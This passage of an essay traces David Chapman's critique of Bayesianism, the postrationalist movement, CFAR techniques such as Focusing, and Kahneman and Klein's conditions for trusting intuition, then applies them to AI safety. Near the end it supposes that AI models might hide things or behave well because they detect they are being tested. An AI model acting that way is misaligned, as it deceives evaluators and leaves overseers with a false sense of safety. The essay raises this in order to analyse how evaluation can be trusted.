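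Alexander replied in *On first looking into Chapman’s “Pop Bayesianism”*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, that Bayesianism seems obvious only to people who have already absorbed it. He compared it with two other attitudes. Aristotelians, as he called them, accept only proven claims, so they say nobody can really be an atheist because nobody can prove there is no God. People with the second attitude, which he named after the writer Robert Anton Wilson, think it best to believe nothing because nothing is certain. A Bayesian can say that God's nonexistence is 60% likely and revise that to 50% or 70% as evidence comes in.

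Alexander had met people who thought in the first way. When he was a medical student, his group discussed whether to commit a man to psychiatric care against his will. Another student wanted to do so if there was any chance at all that the man would shoot himself. Alexander pointed out that there was some chance the student would shoot himself too, but the student thought he was joking. Alexander granted that people handle uncertainty well in familiar situations, but he thought they needed a theory for subjects where instinct fails them, such as religion, politics and charity.

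Chapman answered in the comments that "Bayesianism" seemed to mean either always applying Bayes' theorem or paying attention to evidence and avoiding false certainty. He thought the first was far too narrow an account of good thinking. He called the second excellent advice but nearly empty, and said plenty of people follow it without having heard of Bayes. He also doubted that many people are Aristotelians. Someone who believes that saturated fat causes heart disease "because it is true" may just mean that scientists say so and are good at finding out.

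The hospital story shows that an intelligent person can treat any risk, however small, as decisive. But the student needed only the idea that risks come in degrees, which a frequentist could have taught him. Alexander therefore successfully defended a modest kind of Bayesianism, but not the stronger view of Jaynes and Yudkowsky that one mathematical law is the standard for all reasoning. Chapman most wanted to dispute that stronger view.

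### Meta-rationality

When readers asked Chapman what he would put in place of Bayesianism, he replied in *Thinking about thinking* that before anyone can use Bayes' theorem, someone has to list the hypotheses, decide what counts as evidence and, for a decision, list the possible actions. Suppose researchers want to find the cause of manic depression. For every grain of sand in the universe, there is a hypothesis that this grain is the sole cause. Researchers can't test all these hypotheses and don't need to, because they know that sand has nothing to do with it. They can't derive this knowledge from logic or Bayes' theorem, so they rely on a general understanding of the world, usually without noticing.

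Chapman's own work on drug design is a more realistic example. In the early 1990s his team wanted to predict which molecules would fit into a slot in a protein. Chemists usually described a molecule by listing which atoms were bonded to which. Chapman says predictions from these lists didn't work because fit depends on the molecule's shape. Another group divided space into small cubes and recorded which ones the molecule filled. This captured the shape but produced too many numbers (125,000 for a grid 50 cubes on a side), most of them irrelevant. Chapman's colleague Ajay Jain measured the distances from a set of fixed points to the nearest part of the molecule's surface, which worked very well.

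A Bayesian could have compared the three descriptions by how well each predicted the results, and would have preferred Jain's, but only after Jain had thought of it. Popperians make the same point about new theories, and Chapman extends it to the words people use to describe their data.

In *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, David Chapman uses "rationality" for systematic, formal methods and "meta-rationality" for informal reasoning about which methods to use, how to fit them to a situation and when to drop them. He thinks formal methods are hugely valuable, but he wants to show that they fail even at what they are designed to do unless someone uses them with judgment. He therefore sets aside the familiar complaint that they neglect love and poetry.

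*The probability of green cheese* gives an example of when to drop a method. An astronomer points a telescope at a small crater on the moon, and well-tested software reports a 0.9837 probability that the crater contains green cheese. The astronomer doesn't believe it and wonders whether a cleaner dropped a crumb of cheese on a lens. Suppose the prior for cheese in the crater is one in a trillion, the prior for a crumb is one in a million, and either would produce this reading. The crumb is then a million times as likely, so the astronomer should be 99.9999% sure of it. Then the astronomer remembers that it is April Fools' Day and a colleague could have altered the software. If the prior for a prank is one in a thousand, the probability of a crumb falls to about 0.1%.

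Both calculations applied Bayes' theorem correctly, but the first gave a badly wrong answer because its list of hypotheses was too short. One can add "something else" to the list, but, as Chapman says, estimating its probability requires a model of the rest of the universe. Leonard Savage, who derived an agent's probabilities from its choices, called such a simplified list a small world. He accepted that people may have to choose one by judgment and experience, without exact general rules.

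Some philosophers have tried to extend the Bayesian model to cover awareness growth, which happens when a reasoner thinks of something new. De Canson argues in *Beliefs about unobserved* that awareness grows by refinement, in which the reasoner divides possibilities already under consideration. The astronomer, for example, might divide "the reading is wrong" into "wrong because of a crumb" and "wrong because of a prank". Refinement describes the change after it has happened, but it doesn't help the astronomer think of the prank.

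Chapman (2024) argues in *Meta-rational practices* that there can be no technical manual for meta-rationality, because ordinary rationality is enough wherever a definite method will work. He imagines a team whose mathematical model of an epidemic leaves out growing religious opposition to the harsh control measures, because nobody can quantify it. The team can no longer trust the model's predictions, but might still use it as a rough guide to what affects what. To decide well whether to do so, the team needs to know about both epidemics and the people involved.

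Bayesians could reply that a person who chooses well must be approximating Bayesian reasoning unconsciously. Chapman compares this to believers who credit God with whatever science hasn't yet explained. He and a colleague had written programs that handled uncertain situations by examining their immediate surroundings each time they had to act, and anyone could check that the code contained no probabilities. The programs show that an engineer can build something that handles uncertainty well without thinking about Bayes, though they don't refute Yudkowsky's view that such methods work by approximating Bayesian reasoning.

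Alexander made a better objection in a comment, which Drossbucket's sympathetic 2017 guide *Metarationality* quotes at length. He argued that people can judge by eye where a projectile will land much faster than Archimedes could have calculated it, but that it was still worth inventing mathematical physics, which gradually took over tasks that had depended on skill. He hoped the same would happen with thinking. Chapman answered that he would love a tidy system for how to think, but that searching for one distracts people from finding useful, untidy rules of thumb.

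Recent AI gives each of them some support. AI forecasters now use explicit historical frequencies for many estimates that people used to leave to judgment, as Alexander would have expected. But the neural networks behind these systems learned from data how to describe the world, and nobody can write down most of what they learned as a tidy set of rules.

### The people who took the name

Chapman wrote mostly about technical reasoning, but many people who came to call themselves postrationalists were at least as interested in how to live. Gordon Seidoh Worley thinks he introduced the word to his circle in Berkeley. In *A Short History of Postrationality*, he writes that around 2014 or 2015, he and some friends noticed that people they knew had been through CFAR's workshops and still weren't achieving their goals. They started a reading group to find out what was missing. Their reading included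 a tennis manual with ideas close to Zen, a guide to improvised theatre with a chapter on masks and trance, and the work of the psychologist Robert Kegan.

Kegan describes adult development as a series of stages. At the third stage, people depend on others for approval and direction. At the fourth, they can reason within a system of their own, and at the fifth, they can move between systems. The group thought rationalists were at stage four and saw itself as heading for stage five. Drossbucket finds the theory compelling but its evidence unimpressive, and calls it obnoxious to tell critics that they haven't developed far enough to understand. Telling them this is also a bad way to argue, because any objection can be dismissed as a sign of immaturity.

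Tara Isabella Burton's *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023) described the wider movement as a loose network, mostly on Twitter, of former rationalists, effective altruists and people close to them. They were much more open than rationalists to religious ritual, tarot and meditation, and to combining intellectual and bodily life. One of them, a pastor's son who had lost his faith, had run a rationalist reading group before he turned to Nietzsche and myth.

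Tyler Alterman, once director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Burton that his time there had been like a vitamin deficiency. He had believed that to think clearly he had to give up the kinds of creativity he considered useless, and he had chosen friends for their value as allies against existential risk. Depression and a long illness changed his mind. He came to see intuition as "an incredibly powerful epistemic tool" that rationalists ignored because they associated it with mysticism.

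Alterman made two separate claims. Friendship and ritual can be good for people without teaching them anything about the world, so his recovery is not evidence that intuition is accurate. Postrationalists often conflate the two claims, though some distinguish them carefully. In *a postrationalist syllabus*, eigenrobot names Sarah Perry as the movement's most important writer and recommends an essay in which she uses anthropology to explain how seemingly irrational rituals may be useful. A reader can accept such an explanation without sharing the participants' beliefs.

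Worley says his typical day has improved from a three or four out of ten to a nine. He admits that he never measured this properly and that much of the improvement came from Buddhist practice. His account is even weaker evidence than CFAR's survey of its workshop participants. He regretted the word "postrationality" almost immediately, because it gave an excuse to people who had never learned to reason carefully.

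### Focusing and internal double crux

Mainstream rationalists were also becoming more interested in feelings. A former CFAR employee told Burton that people there called a seemingly irrational attraction a "pica", after the compulsion to eat things like dirt, which can be a sign of poor nutrition. They took such an attraction as a sign of an unmet need and asked what the need was.

CFAR also taught Focusing, a technique that the philosopher and psychologist Eugene Gendlin developed after studying recordings of psychotherapy. He had noticed that the clients who improved tended to pause and search for words for something they could feel but not yet describe. He called this a felt sense, and taught people to find one in six steps:

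1. Set other worries aside and choose one problem.
2. Notice how the problem as a whole feels in the body, without analysing it.
3. Find a word, phrase or image for the feeling.
4. Compare the word with the feeling, and change it until it fits.
5. Ask what it is about the problem that feels this way, and wait for an answer.
6. Accept whatever comes, even if it is unwelcome, before judging it.

Suppose a researcher is uneasy about a project. She tries describing the feeling as "worried", which doesn't fit, and then as "trapped", which does. When she asks herself what is trapping her, she realizes that she promised her funder a result before running the experiment. She knew this all along but hadn't accounted for it in her plans.

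Internal double crux applies CFAR's method for resolving disagreements to a conflict within one person, such as wanting to change jobs but never sending an application:

1. Give each side of the conflict a name that it would accept.
2. Let the side that feels more urgent make one point.
3. Have the other side say what is true in that point, and then make one of its own.
4. Continue in turn, using Focusing to check that the words fit the feelings.
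5. When a plan emerges that both sides accept, imagine carrying it out, and start again if the reluctance returns.

The idea that reluctance may contain information the official plan has ignored is sensible, and very different from treating intuition mainly as a source of error. But Focusing only tests whether words match a feeling. A person could find words that perfectly fit a dread of AI even if the dread were groundless. Similarly, when two sides of one person agree, the person hasn't gained any new evidence.

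### When intuition deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, is the best guide to when an intuition is accurate. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein had studied experts who make good decisions under pressure. In one of Klein's cases, a fire lieutenant fighting what he thought was a small kitchen fire sensed that something was wrong and ordered his crew out of the house just before the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, and he worked out only later that it had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire.

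Kahneman and Klein found that they largely agreed. They held that intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters, chess players and nurses often meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't. Confidence doesn't show that an intuition is trustworthy, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition is met.

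Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who prided himself on sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected them.

Judgments about AI differ greatly on both conditions:

| Judgment | Regular environment? | Prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a change to a model's training will improve its scores | Mostly | Yes, often within days |
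| Whether a model is hiding something in a test | Partly, though each new model may differ | Only if the testers know the truth, as when they trained the model to hide it |
| How capable AI will be in three years | Trends have been fairly steady | Slow, with few cases to learn from |
| Whether AI far more capable than people would take control | Nobody knows | None |

An experienced engineer's hunch about a training run therefore deserves a good deal of weight, but the same engineer's hunch about human extinction does not, whether it is alarming or reassuring. Kahneman and Klein warned that experts often fail to notice where their skill ends, so someone with excellent intuitions about neural networks may feel as sure about extinction as about a training run. AI researchers may also, like the typhoid doctor, learn from misleading results. If models behave well because they detect that they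 are being tested, every successful test will strengthen a false sense of safety.

Kahneman and Klein thought that when the conditions for reliable intuition aren't met, simple formulas often do better than experts because they apply weak patterns consistently. But people need past cases to build such a formula, and there are none for AI takeover.

Intuition can still help people decide what to investigate. If a researcher feels uneasy about an argument that a model is safe, Focusing might help her find the step she doubts. She can then test that step with an experiment. This is worthwhile even if her unease is unreliable, as long as the experiment takes little effort.

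### What rationalists say in reply

Many rationalists think the Sequences already contained whatever is right in this criticism. In the LessWrong discussion *How can we stop talking past each other*, one participant estimates that Yudkowsky had made 90% of the same points against older ideas of rationality, and says Chapman's real target is a philosophical tradition much older than LessWrong. The post's author replies that Chapman also criticized Yudkowsky's Bayesianism directly.

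Yudkowsky had recognized the problem of choosing hypotheses. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), he argued that picking out the right answer from 100 million possibilities takes about 27 bits of evidence, since each bit halves the number of possibilities. Scientists have therefore gathered most of the evidence they need by the time they have one hypothesis worth testing. This is a useful way to think about how much evidence a new idea needs before it deserves attention. But someone who knows the search takes 27 bits still doesn't know how to search, which was Chapman's point.

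Rationalists also often reply that rationality means whatever reliably helps people achieve their goals, so meditating is rational if it works. *A Short History of Postrationality* answers that rationalists say this but still try to solve most problems by thinking harder. The definition also brings back Chapman's original complaint, because if everything that works counts as rationality, the word gives no guidance about what to do.

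In *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, Alexander argues that critics keep accusing rationalists of faults that rationalists worry about more than anyone, such as ignoring expertise or trusting reason too much. He expects rationalists to make new mistakes instead. The first commenter objected that Alexander was answering a straw man. The community's own bias research also shows that recognizing a fault is not enough to correct it.

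A stronger rationalist complaint is that postrationalists commit themselves to little. Yudkowsky joked in 2020 that they were too "post" to share a thesis. The anonymous essay *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021) quotes the joke but identifies three themes: that believing false things can be useful, that there are no universal laws of thought, and that the rationalist outlook is too negative and calculating. A LessWrong commenter whom Drossbucket quotes says the Sequences gave readers a set of mental tools, while the "post-" prefix is mainly a claim to higher status.

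This is fair to much of the movement but less so to Chapman. He does say that Bayes' theorem can't supply the hypotheses or the terms for describing the evidence, but he is much vaguer about what to do instead. His advice amounts to working through examples, learning many kinds of mathematics and re-examining the real situation, which most good scientists already do.

### Influence on AI safety

Little is known about whether any of this has changed AI safety research, let alone improved it. CFAR taught its techniques to many people who worked on AI or hoped to, but it never tested whether they did better research as a result. Worley knows of only five to seven people who say his writing was important to them.

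Postrationalism's clearest influence is on Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. In *Against strong bayesianism*, he doubted that the ideal Bayesian reasoner is a good guide to advanced AI. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, he borrowed an example from Chapman, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of an eggplant. The answer is true to a chemist but false to someone who is thirsty, so nobody can give the statement a probability without first deciding what it is for. Forecasts about AI have the same difficulty. Surveyed researchers gave very different dates for when machines will be able to do every task and when they will be able to do every occupation.

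MIRI's retreat from the theory of ideal agents also looks like something Chapman would have recommended, but its leaders gave other reasons for it. Critics of Bayesianism can still worry about AI. Chapman, for example, wrote *Better without AI*, a book about how to avert what he calls a moderate apocalypse.
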